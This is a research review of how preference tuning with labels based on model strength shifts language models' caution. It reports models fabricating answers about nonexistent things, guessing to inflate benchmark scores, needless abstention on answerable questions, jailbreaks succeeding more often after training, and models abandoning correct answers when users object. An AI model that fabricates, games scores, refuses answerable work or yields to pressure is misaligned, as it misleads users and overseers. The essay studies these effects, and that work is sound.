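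In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) measured repetition and invention separately. They took 100 questions that ask for a list, such as the comics drawn by a particular artist, and replaced the subject with a made-up name. Each prompt announced a list of 25 items and left the model to complete it. They tested Pythia, a family of models that share the same training data but differ in size. Models with fewer than one billion parameters invented about 15% of the items, while larger ones invented more than 30%.

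The small Pythia models filled the list by repeating items already on it, so they weren't more honest than the larger ones. No Pythia model of any size abstained. If a repetitive list like this were the rejected answer in a pair, DPO would teach the student to repeat itself less without making it less cautious.

Pythia is also a poor guide to real preference data, where the answers usually come from chat models. When Ivgi and colleagues tested chat models on lists of real facts, most repeated themselves less and invented more than their untuned versions did. The largest, Llama 3 70B, was an exception and often cut the list short or changed the subject. When the prompt told chat models to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all of them invented more.

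### Questions about things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a better test of the premise because it asks chat models questions that have no true answer and counts explicit abstentions. The questions use about 62,000 names of things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen made these names by recombining parts of real ones, producing terms such as "entermolecule chemistry" and events such as the "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

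For each name, the researchers asked whether the thing exists, what it is, and when and where it arose or took place. A language model judged whether each answer was an abstention, which included voicing doubt, questioning the premise and asking for context. Any other answer counted as a fabrication. The judge agreed with four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

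The table shows the percentage of answers that were fabricated, averaged over the four kinds of question, for a sample of 1,060 terms and 1,200 named events, works and places.

| Model | Made-up terms | Made-up events, works and places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.2 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 9.6 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | 5.1 |
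| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.3 | 21.0 |

Among Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the larger models abstained more often. The weaker models in this range were therefore less cautious, and labeling their answers by model strength should teach a student model to admit ignorance more often. But the 32-billion model fabricated answers more than twice as often as the 14-billion one, so the weaker model is the more cautious one if a developer pairs those two.

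Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 1.7B fabricate at similar rates on average, but their rates differ by type of question. When asked whether a made-up event, work or place existed, the 32B model fabricated in 8.0% of its answers and the 1.7B model in 13.6%. When asked where it was, the 32B model fabricated more often, in 43.1% of its answers compared with 33.3% for the 1.7B model. A student trained to prefer the larger model's answers could become better at saying that an invented festival doesn't exist, but also more likely to make up a location when asked where it was held.

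Part of Olmo 3's preference data pairs preferred answers from Qwen3 32B with rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B. Jung and Gonen did not test the 0.6B model, and their results for the 1.7B model may not carry over to one a third of its size. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested both models in the pair and found factual support for only 8.7% of the claims in the 0.6B model's biographies, compared with 65.1% for the 32B model. Chakrabarti did not count how often the models declined to make claims, so the propensity gap for this pair remains unknown.

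It is also unclear whether the Qwen3 models in the table reasoned at length before answering, which is optional for them. Jung and Gonen kept the default generation settings and do not report whether reasoning was on. This could matter a good deal, since the dedicated reasoning models in their test fabricated more than most others. DeepSeek-R1 32B, for example, fabricated in 47% of its answers.

The Llama results support the premise. The 70-billion-parameter model fabricated answers roughly twice as often as the 8-billion one on terms and four times as often on events, works and places. But the two models come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3, so changes in training could explain some of the difference.

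Differences between model families were larger than most of the differences between sizes. Among models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, fabrication rates ranged from 8% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 71% for Google's Gemma 3 12B. Gemma 2 9B, a smaller and older Google model, fabricated in 15% of its answers. If a developer ranked Gemma 3 above Gemma 2, abstention alone would reveal the label 78% of the time in the resulting pairs on questions like these.

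Specialised training also changed how often models of the same size fabricated. On made-up medical terms, Gemma 3 4B fabricated in 90% of its answers and a medical version of the same model in 47%. But medical training raised a Mistral model's rate from 67% to 76%.

Made-up names are an artificial test, but models respond to them much as they do to obscure real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on made-up names correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare real concepts and at 0.31 with abstention on common ones. The models that abstained most on made-up names also tended to abstain more on common concepts, so their good results partly reflect a general reluctance to answer. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 still contained false claims about something else.

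### When larger models abstain in better places

The overall rate of abstention can stay the same while the abstentions move from questions a model could have answered to questions it couldn't. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report figures that show this in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*. They tested models that take images and text on questions a person might ask a household robot. Half the questions could be answered from the robot's video. The other half could not, for example because they asked what was in a closed box or asked about a teddy bear that wasn't there.

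On the unanswerable questions, abstention in the Qwen3-VL family rose from 23.6% at 2 billion parameters to 27.9% at 4 billion and 33.9% at 8 billion, then slipped to 31.3% at 32 billion. Wu and colleagues also report precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted. Since the two halves of the test are equal in size, precision and the rates above together give the rate of needless abstention:

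$$\text{needless rate} = \text{warranted rate} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}} .$$

Across the answerable and unanswerable halves, the 2-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models each abstained on roughly 18% of questions. Precision, the share of those abstentions that were on unanswerable questions, was 66.6% for the smaller model and 87.5% for the larger one. The smaller model therefore abstained on about 12% of answerable questions, and the larger one on about 4%.

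The overall propensity gap for this pair is therefore close to zero, but the larger model abstained 8 points more often when it should have abstained and 7 points less often when it should have answered. A student that learned both differences would become better at judging when to answer.

To learn when to abstain, a model would have to recognise which questions are unanswerable. Wu and colleagues found reason to doubt that fine-tuning teaches this. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of when to abstain from questions about images, and it then recognised more than 80% of the unanswerable ones. But it did almost as well with random images or none, so it had mostly learned which wordings go with abstention.

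The pattern changed in versions of the same family that reason before answering. There, the larger model abstained less on both unanswerable and answerable questions, as the premise predicts. Abstention on unanswerable questions was 25.6% at 2 billion parameters and 21.7% at 32 billion, and needless abstention fell from about 9% to 2%.

### Current frontier models

The differences are just as wide among recent models. In October 2026, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues gave eight of them 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research (*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*). Every question included the option "I abstain from answering". When the correct answer was also an option, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol did so 0.2% of the time, while ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time. Two Gemini models abstained on about 6% of questions, and three Claude models on 36% to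 49%.

ChatGPT Astra was also the most accurate of the eight when it chose to answer. If a developer paired its answers with Terra's and marked the stronger model's answer as the chosen one, someone guessing on these questions could find the chosen answer about 81% of the time by picking the abstention. The three Claude models showed the opposite pattern. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate and abstained least, at 36.1%, while Claude Sonnet 5 was the least accurate and abstained most, at 48.5%.

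Wilcox and colleagues call these abstentions false because one of the options was correct, but that label is harsh when the model couldn't identify the correct option. Their second condition, which replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, is more informative. Abstention rose by only 5 points on average, so most of the variation between models came from a general tendency to answer or abstain regardless of the options. These results come from a format that explicitly offers abstention, so the same models may behave differently in open conversation.

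### Why a higher score can mean more guessing

So far "stronger" has mostly meant larger or newer. Developers also rank models by benchmark scores, and this can create a gap in caution between models with the same knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and admitting ignorance earns zero, so guessing has the higher expected score however small $p$ is.

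Suppose two models take a 100-question test with four options per question. Both know the answers to 60. On the remaining 40, one guesses at random and the other abstains.

| | Guesser | Abstainer |
|---|---|---|
| Right because the model knew | 60 | 60 |
| Right by luck | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Benchmark score | 70 | 60 |

The guesser scores 10 points higher, though it knows no more than the other model and makes 30 more errors. If a developer used these scores to decide whose answers to mark as chosen, the two models' answers would differ only on the 40 questions that neither can answer, so the labels would reflect willingness to guess and not knowledge. In all 40 pairs, the chosen answer would be a guess and the rejected one an admission of ignorance, and 30 of those guesses would be wrong.

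Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains something made up. A ranking based on a judge's preferences could therefore have the same bias.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. The average gain from answering is then

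$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of one half, each error costs one point. The guesser in the example drops to 40 points and the abstainer keeps its 60, so the strength label would switch sides.

Real models can differ almost as sharply as these two. OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. A developer who ranked them by accuracy would choose o4-mini's answers and penalise abstention, while one who ranked them by release date would choose gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers and reward it. The propensity gap is 51 points either way, but its sign depends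 on the ranking.

A model can also gain knowledge and start guessing more at the same time. The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's results for two of its reasoning models on PersonQA, an internal test. The newer model, o3, was accurate on 59% of questions, compared with 47% for o1, but its hallucination rate was 33%, compared with 16% for o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false.

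The argument about scoring does not show that larger models guess more than smaller ones. Guessing raises a small model's score too, and a company that tunes every size of a family for the same benchmarks encourages guessing equally in all of them. A gap in caution would arise if the company tuned some sizes harder than others, or if a developer chose generators by their scores.

OpenAI gives a separate reason why small models might be more cautious. A model with no knowledge of Māori can easily recognise that it can't answer a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. If so, the gap in caution would be largest on subjects where the weaker model has no knowledge and the stronger one has a little. The made-up names are only a partial test of this, since no model has any knowledge of them. On those names, the smallest Qwen3 model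 fabricated more than the next three sizes, so it did not recognise its lack of knowledge more easily.

### The sign of the gap by type of caution

The table lists the gaps from these studies in percentage points. A negative gap means the weaker model is more cautious, so strength labels should make a student less cautious. For made-up concepts, the figures average the results for terms and for events, works and places. For the Arctic questions, the figures are from the condition where a correct option was available, and the model with higher accuracy on the test counts as stronger.

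The negative gaps make the worry about strength labels realistic, but a developer can't predict the gap's sign from model size alone and would have to measure it on the dataset's prompts. The evidence is least certain for hedging, because none of these studies reports it by model size separately from abstention.

| Type of caution | Stronger over weaker model | Gap | Expected effect on the student | Data |
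|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing opinion questions | Llama 2 70B over 7B | −41 or lower | Less caution | Wang and colleagues |
| Refusing opinion questions | Mistral 7B, newer over older | Positive | More caution | Wang and colleagues |
| Abstaining on made-up concepts | Qwen3 14B over 1.7B | +14 | More caution | Jung and Gonen |
| Abstaining on made-up concepts | Qwen3 32B over 1.7B | +3 | Little change overall | Jung and Gonen |
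| Abstaining on made-up concepts | Qwen3 32B over 14B | −11 | Less caution | Jung and Gonen |
| Abstaining on made-up concepts | Llama 3.3 70B over Llama 3.1 8B | −13 | Less caution | Jung and Gonen |
| Abstaining on made-up concepts | Gemma 3 12B over Gemma 2 9B | −56 | Less caution | Jung and Gonen |
| Abstaining on unanswerable robot questions | Qwen3-VL 32B over 2B, without reasoning | +8 | More caution | Wu and colleagues |
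| Abstaining on unanswerable robot questions | Qwen3-VL 32B over 2B, with reasoning | −4 | Less caution | Wu and colleagues |
| Abstaining on Arctic science | ChatGPT Astra over ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | +63 | More caution | Wilcox and colleagues |
| Abstaining on Arctic science | Claude Fable 5.1 over Claude Sonnet 5 | −12 | Less caution | Wilcox and colleagues |
| Hedging | Any | Unknown | Unknown | None |

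## Tülu 3 trained on a small model's answers over a smaller one's

In July 2025, Geng and colleagues tested fairly directly whether a student picks up a difference in caution between the two models that generate its training answers. They trained a student on pairs of answers labelled by model strength, then gave the same six safety tests to the student and to the models that had written the answers. With the generators that produced the best benchmark scores, the student still refused plain harmful requests, but jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals, worked much more often. Jailbreak resistance also fell when a judge labelled the pairs, and when the stronger generator was the more resistant one, so strength labels probably explain only part of the loss.

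### The student and its training data

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) made the student, an 8-billion-parameter model called Tülu-3-8B-SFT, by training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate answers to about 939,000 prompts. About 111,000 of the prompts came from datasets about safety and about requests that a model should decline, which also included harmless requests that look similar. This made the student unusually cautious, so it had more caution to lose. It averaged 93.1 on six safety tests, compared with 75.2 for Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. A version trained without the safety datasets averaged 74.7.

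They then built about 271,000 judge-labelled preference pairs. For each prompt, they drew four models from a large pool and had GPT-4o rate each model's answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. GPT-4o did not rate safety, so it could easily have scored a helpful answer to a harmful request above a refusal.

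Geng and colleagues kept the student and the prompts but replaced the answers and the labels. They had 264,806 prompts after removing duplicates. For each prompt, they took the chosen answer from a small model and the rejected answer from the next size down in the same family. They made three datasets this way, using Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B, and Llama 3.2 3B over 1B.

They trained a student on each of their own datasets with a version of DPO that adjusts for answer length, tuning the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of pairs separately for each. For the judge-labelled comparison, they tested the model that Lambert and colleagues had released instead of training a new one. The students therefore differ in how they were trained as well as in their training data.

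### Safety scores before and after training

Geng and colleagues use three of the safety tests to measure whether a model refuses unsafe prompts, and the other three to measure jailbreak resistance. A classifier decides whether each response is a refusal, and higher scores are better. The table lists the students ordered by their average score on the eleven general benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and truthfulness.

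| Preference pairs | Label | General benchmarks | Refusal of unsafe prompts | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT student) | None | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | Size | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | Size | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | GPT-4o | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | Size | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |

A developer who looked only at the general benchmarks would pick the student in the last row, which is the easiest to jailbreak. Its score on one of the three jailbreak tests, which has 300 prompts, fell from 87.7 to 62.3. It therefore failed to refuse about 76 more prompts, far too many to put down to chance. But the 0.9-point drop in average resistance for the student trained on Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B could easily be noise.

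The average score for refusing unsafe prompts barely moved because two small changes offset each other. All four trained students scored below the SFT student's 98.8 on HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, but above its 90.7 on XSTest. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that look unsafe, and a model gets credit for answering the harmless ones.

The most likely explanation is that the students became slightly less inclined to refuse prompts of any kind, which would lower their HarmBench scores and raise their XSTest scores. If so, they lost a little caution that was warranted as well as some that was needless. But the published XSTest scores don't separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, and the changes are small. For the student trained on Qwen 3B over 1.5B, they amount to about 8 of 321 prompts on HarmBench and 13 of 450 on XSTest.

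### Did the labels favour the model that was easier to jailbreak?

Geng and colleagues suggest that the student in the last row lost so much resistance because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. Their explanation applies the hypothesis about strength labels to refusals, and is based on a measured difference in how easily the two models can be jailbroken.

We can roughly estimate how the gap affects the labels by treating the generators' scores (57.6 for Qwen 3B and 71.1 for Qwen 1.5B) as refusal rates and assuming that the two models refuse independently. On about 30% of jailbreak prompts, the 3B model would comply while the 1.5B model refused, and the label would mark compliance as better. The reverse would happen on about 17%. When only one of the models refused, the labels would therefore favour compliance almost twice as often as refusal.

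In the other two pairs of generators, the larger model was more resistant to jailbreaks, so if this explanation is right, the size labels should have made the student more resistant too.

| Generators | Chosen model's resistance | Rejected model's resistance | Gap | Change in the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | −13.5 | −15.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | +4.3 | −0.9 |
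| Llama 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | +6.1 | −8.1 |

Neither student became more resistant. The Llama pair had the most favourable gap of the three, but its student's score still fell 8 points from 90.1. A ceiling on the scores can't explain the drop, because a ceiling only stops a score from rising, and the student had almost 10 points left to gain.

Results on the separate tests are also mixed for the Qwen 3B pair itself. The explanation fits the 300-prompt test well, where Qwen 3B scored 49.0 and Qwen 1.5B scored 77.7. But on WildJailbreakTest, Qwen 3B scored slightly higher than Qwen 1.5B (56.0 against 53.6), and the student's score still fell from 86.6 to 78.8. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because a student could carry over a habit from one kind of jailbreak prompt to another. It does show that the gap between the two models on a particular test is a poor guide to how the student's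 score on that test will change.

Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B, the only pair with an unfavourable gap, produced the largest loss of resistance, as the hypothesis predicts. A reasonable reading is that preference tuning on these prompts reduces resistance whatever the labels are, and that the unfavourable gap reduces it further. The loss was 4 points larger than with the judge-labelled data, 7 points larger than with the Llama pair and 14 or 15 points larger than with the other Qwen pair. With only one student per dataset, there is no good way to choose among these estimates of the gap's effect.

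### Shared prompts and other causes

Geng and colleagues offer a different explanation for the general decline. They conjecture that the prompts, which are essentially the same in all four datasets, gave the students little chance to learn about safety. If two models respond to a prompt equally safely, preferring one response to the other teaches a student nothing about refusing.

The prompts included safety material. About 64,000 of the 425,000 prompts that Lambert and colleagues drew on for preference tuning across model sizes came from their safety datasets, although they don't give the number in the 8-billion-parameter model's final mix. A shortage of useful differences would explain why resistance didn't rise, but it doesn't explain as well why resistance fell. Losses also ranged from 1 to 15 points with the same prompts, so the answers, the labels or the training settings must matter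 too.

Lambert and colleagues' results support the idea that DPO generally makes models less safe. Average safety scores fell from SFT to DPO at all three model sizes, from 93.1 to 87.2 at 8 billion parameters, from 94.4 to 89.0 at 70 billion and from 87.7 to 85.5 at 405 billion. All three models learned from a judge's labels.

In the next stage of training, Lambert and colleagues rewarded the models for solving mathematics problems and following instructions that a program could check. This stage used no preference pairs. The safety score fell again at the two smaller sizes, to 85.5 and 88.3, but rose to 86.7 at the largest. A model's safety score can evidently fall even when no one marks a cautious answer as worse.

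Further training of almost any kind may weaken what the student learned from its safety examples. The first table fits this idea. Across all four datasets, students that improved more on the general benchmarks lost more jailbreak resistance. Those students had probably changed more, and may also have become more willing to follow instructions, including those in a jailbreak prompt. But four models are too few to establish the pattern, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the generators, because the pair with the unfavourable gap also produced the largest general gain.

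Training on Qwen 1.5B's answers over Qwen 0.5B's may have had so little effect on safety because many of the rejected answers were incoherent. The rejected answers averaged 1,318 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 777 for the chosen ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. If so, many of the answer pairs mainly taught the student to prefer coherent text, which has little to do with refusing.

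Two further experiments would help separate the effect of the labels from other effects. The first is to swap the chosen and rejected answers in the pairs from Qwen 3B and Qwen 1.5B. If the gap caused the loss, the student should keep more of its resistance, although its other abilities would probably suffer. The second is to compare students trained on the same answers with different labels. Geng and colleagues trained such a student on the Qwen pairs, relabelled by GPT-4o, but they report only its general benchmark scores. The judge-labelled model in their safety comparison learned from different answers by different, mostly larger models, so its 11-point loss can't be attributed to the labels alone.

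### What happened to truthfulness

For truthfulness, Geng and colleagues do compare the two sets of labels on the same answers. The student's TruthfulQA score rose from 46.8 to 57.7 with labels based on model size, and to 62.4 with GPT-4o's labels. The labels differed on only a fifth of the pairs, so those pairs account for the 4.7-point difference, unless the training settings, which were tuned separately, also contributed.

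The student thus learned to favour true statements from strength labels, and learned this more effectively from judge labels. This makes sense, because honesty and truthfulness were two of the four qualities that GPT-4o rated. The gain probably doesn't come from seeing the test questions in training, because Lambert and colleagues removed TruthfulQA questions from the dataset known to contain them. Which model serves as the judge may matter less than whether a judge is used. When Lambert and colleagues compared five language models as judges on a smaller dataset, the students' TruthfulQA scores differed by at most 0.7 points.

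Among these generators, the larger models happened to be more truthful. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, Qwen 3B scored 57.2 and Qwen 1.5B scored 46.5, and the two Llama models were about as far apart. But when Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) introduced the benchmark, the largest models in most families were the least truthful, apparently because they had learned popular misconceptions more thoroughly. Ranking those models' answers by size would have rewarded falsehoods on questions like the benchmark's.

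As with jailbreaks, the gap between the generators did not reliably predict how much the student changed. Qwen 1.5B scored only 1.1 points higher than Qwen 0.5B on TruthfulQA, but the student trained on their answers gained 5.3 points, which put it above both.

### What the TruthfulQA score leaves out

A model gets credit for admitting ignorance on some versions of TruthfulQA but not others. In the original version, the model writes an answer and a person judges whether it contains a false statement. Lin and colleagues count "I don't know" and "No comment" as truthful, and they separately score whether the answer is informative.

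Lambert and colleagues use a multiple-choice version, and Geng and colleagues follow them. Here the model writes nothing. Each question $q$ comes with a set of true answers and a set of false ones, and the score depends on the probability $P(a|q)$ that the model gives to each answer $a$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{a\ \text{true}} P(a|q)}{\sum_{a\ \text{true}} P(a|q) + \sum_{a\ \text{false}} P(a|q)} .$$

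Suppose a student gives the listed true answers a total probability of 0.02 and the listed false ones 0.03. Its score is 0.02 divided by 0.05, or 40 out of 100. If it becomes much more likely to say "I don't know" and all the listed answers become ten times less likely, the totals are 0.002 and 0.003 and the score is still 40. A student could also stop admitting ignorance altogether and keep the same score, as long as the ratio between the two totals didn't change. In the written version, its score would fall whenever it replaced an admission of ignorance with a falsehood.

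Style may also account for some of the gains. *Judging by the cover* (2026) finds that in a two-option version of TruthfulQA, the true answers tend to be longer and hedge more, and 25% of them open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. A simple classifier using six such features, without access to the questions, distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time.

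This could have favoured the student trained on GPT-4o's labels. On a separate set of prompts, that student wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the student trained on size labels did, probably because the judge tended to choose longer answers. If training also made it assign higher probability to longer answers in general, its TruthfulQA score would rise somewhat without any gain in knowledge. Geng and colleagues did not test for this, so it is unclear how much of the 4.7-point difference reflects truthfulness.

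Hedged answers on this test are more likely to be true, so a student that had learned a strong dislike of hedged wording should, other things equal, lose points. All the students gained, which is evidence against a large loss of hedging. The evidence is weak because negation is a much stronger cue than hedging in these answers, and the students may have learned to reject misconceptions instead.

### Kinds of caution that nobody measured

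None of the eleven general benchmarks or six safety tests measures calibration, abstention or sycophancy. Abstention would have been the easiest to add, because one of the benchmarks, PopQA, has questions about obscure people and things that a small model often won't know. A response scores a point on PopQA only if it matches the stored answer. The student trained to prefer Qwen 3B's answers over Qwen 1.5B's matched 31.7% of the stored answers, up from 29.6%. The score doesn't show how often the student abstained on the remaining 68%, or whether it did so less than before.

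The training prompts may well have included some that call for abstention. CoCoNot, one of the datasets Lambert and colleagues used, has about 11,000 prompts that a model should not simply comply with, including incomplete questions and questions with no definite answer. The size labels' effect on how the student handles such questions depends on which of the two Qwen models abstained more often, and Geng and colleagues did not count abstentions.

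## Olmo 3 trained on a 32B model's answers over a 0.6B model's

In late 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, a family of models trained partly on strength labels. It also published the preference pairs and a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from each stage of training, so other researchers could test for changes that the institute had not measured. Safety scores fell during preference tuning in only one of four models. On a test that rewards abstaining, the 7-billion-parameter chat model abstained more often after preference tuning, although strength labels were expected to make models less cautious. But it became more overconfident, and it gave in more often to users who disputed its correct answers. Of these changes, only the giving in has been studied in an experiment that isolates the effect of the labels.

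### The recipe for the Think models

Olmo 3 has two main versions, each with 7 or 32 billion parameters. The Think models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training both with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, in which a program or a language model scores the student's own answers.

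For the Think models, the Olmo 3 team gave 200,000 prompts to Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, both in reasoning mode, and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. They didn't use a judge because it would have needed answers from a varied pool of models, and few openly available models could reason at length. They also wanted very poor rejected answers, to maximize the difference in quality. On ten benchmarks, Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 and Qwen3 0.6B averaged 35.1. Qwen3 32B is more than fifty times the size of Qwen3 0.6B, whereas the generators in the Tülu 3 experiments differed in size by a factor of two or three.

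Ettinger and colleagues compared SFT with DPO on an early 7-billion-parameter Think checkpoint. SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the checkpoint's average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on pairs that ranked those answers above a 0.6B model's raised it to 72.9. They suspect that SFT failed because the checkpoint had already learned from better answers in an earlier round of SFT. DPO raised the score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 58.8 to 66.3 but lowered the score for following precise instructions from 79.7 to 75.2. None of the benchmarks measures caution.

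Ettinger and colleagues may have created a separate propensity gap by filtering only the chosen answers. They filtered these by topic and for text that identified the model as another company's product. When they prepared the SFT data, they also removed answers that mentioned a model's knowledge cutoff. If they did the same to the chosen answers, a caveat such as "my information only goes up to 2024" could appear in rejected answers but hardly ever in chosen ones, regardless of which Qwen model used it more.

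### Mixed labels for the Instruct models

The Instruct models learned from about 260,000 pairs, made up of 125,000 with strength labels, 125,000 with judge labels and 10,000 longer conversations (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). The strength-labelled pairs again came from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, this time with reasoning switched off.

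GPT-4.1 judged the answers in the second group, which came from 23 open models. Ettinger and colleagues' first version of this group did no better than the older preference data from OLMo 2, probably because nearly all the answers were good. They then included answers from weak models for every prompt and used the worst answer as the rejected one. This helped, but it also means that weak models probably wrote many of the rejected answers in this group. If weak models share a cautious habit, training on both groups could penalise it.

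The chosen and rejected versions of each longer conversation differ only in the last turn. Either GPT-4o wrote the chosen turn and GPT-3.5 the rejected one, or the same two Qwen models wrote them. These pairs are also labeled by model strength, which brings the share of the whole dataset labeled this way to just over half.

An early 7-billion-parameter Instruct checkpoint averaged 51.9 on nine benchmarks. Training it on strength-labelled pairs raised the average to 57.6, judge-labelled pairs raised it to 57.4, and the two together raised it to 60.4. One set of reasoning puzzles accounted for more than two thirds of the combined data's lead over strength labels alone. But Curci and colleagues found that answers from the same two Qwen models changed four other students' averages by about 0.3 points or less.

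Ettinger and colleagues also tried to keep the student from learning to write overly long answers. In a fifth of the strength-labelled pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat prompts and longer conversations, they kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This filter probably changed what the student learned from the data about abstention, because it drops a pair if the small model admits ignorance in one line and the large model writes a page, but keeps a pair that differs by a short hedge.

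### Safety and PopQA at each stage

The table gives each model's average on a set of safety tests and its score on PopQA, the benchmark of questions about obscure people and things. Higher is better for both.

| Model | Safety after SFT | After DPO | Final | PopQA after SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
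| 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| 32B Think | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |

Only the 32B Instruct model became less safe during DPO, with its safety score falling by 3.2 points. Its training combined strength labels, judge labels, longer conversations and the length filter, and no run separates their effects. The 7B Instruct model trained on the same kinds of data, and its safety score barely changed.

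The Think models are a purer test, because all their pairs were ranked by model strength. Their safety scores rose slightly. However, the scores started at about 65, so these models had less caution to lose than the Instruct models. About 6% of their prompts came from safety datasets, compared with 10% for the Instruct models.

Reinforcement learning sometimes changed safety much more than DPO did. Ettinger and colleagues later extended the 32B Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. It scored 83.6 on safety, almost 15 points higher than the earlier version, although the extra training used no preference pairs.

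A model can also become less cautious while its average score stays steady, as may have happened with the Tülu students. Bhalla and colleagues' Llama student refused fewer harmful requests after training on Olmo 3's preference data.

PopQA scores rose by 3.9 to 4.8 points during DPO in all four models, then fell by 1.0 to 6.6 points during reinforcement learning. Wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, so a model can raise its score by guessing more often, without gaining knowledge. If a model that abstains on 40 of 100 questions starts guessing on 30 of them and gets 4 right, its score rises by 4 points, but it also makes 26 more errors. Its score would rise by the same amount if it corrected four wrong answers and still abstained on the same 40 questions. The fall during reinforcement learning is also ambiguous, since the models may have abstained more or made more mistakes.

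### Abstention and calibration in the 7B Instruct model

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) counted abstentions at each stage by asking the three 7B Instruct checkpoints 1,000 short factual questions, half of them from PopQA. Moon told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%, and explained that abstaining would earn 75% of the marks for a correct answer. A language model then graded each reply as right, wrong or an abstention.

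Moon reports the share of abstentions, $a$, and a score, $U$, in which each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer costs three. These two figures are enough to work out the share of wrong answers, $w$. The shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 1, so

$$U = (1 - a - w) - 3w, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad w = \frac{1 - a - U}{4}.$$

After SFT, $a$ was 0.48 and $U$ was −0.79, so about 33% of the replies were wrong. The table shows the remaining results and two other measures for the same checkpoints.

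| 7B Instruct | After SFT | After DPO | Final | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 48% | 70% | 70% | Moon |
| Answers wrongly | 33% | 15% | 13% | Calculated from Moon |
| Answers correctly | 19% | 16% | 17% | Calculated from Moon |
| Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions | 18 points | 26 points | 27 points | Moon |
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% | Blank and colleagues |

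During DPO, abstentions rose by 22 points, while wrong answers fell by about 18 points and right answers by about 4. If the extra abstentions had been random, right answers would have fallen by about 8 points. So the student became more cautious, mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

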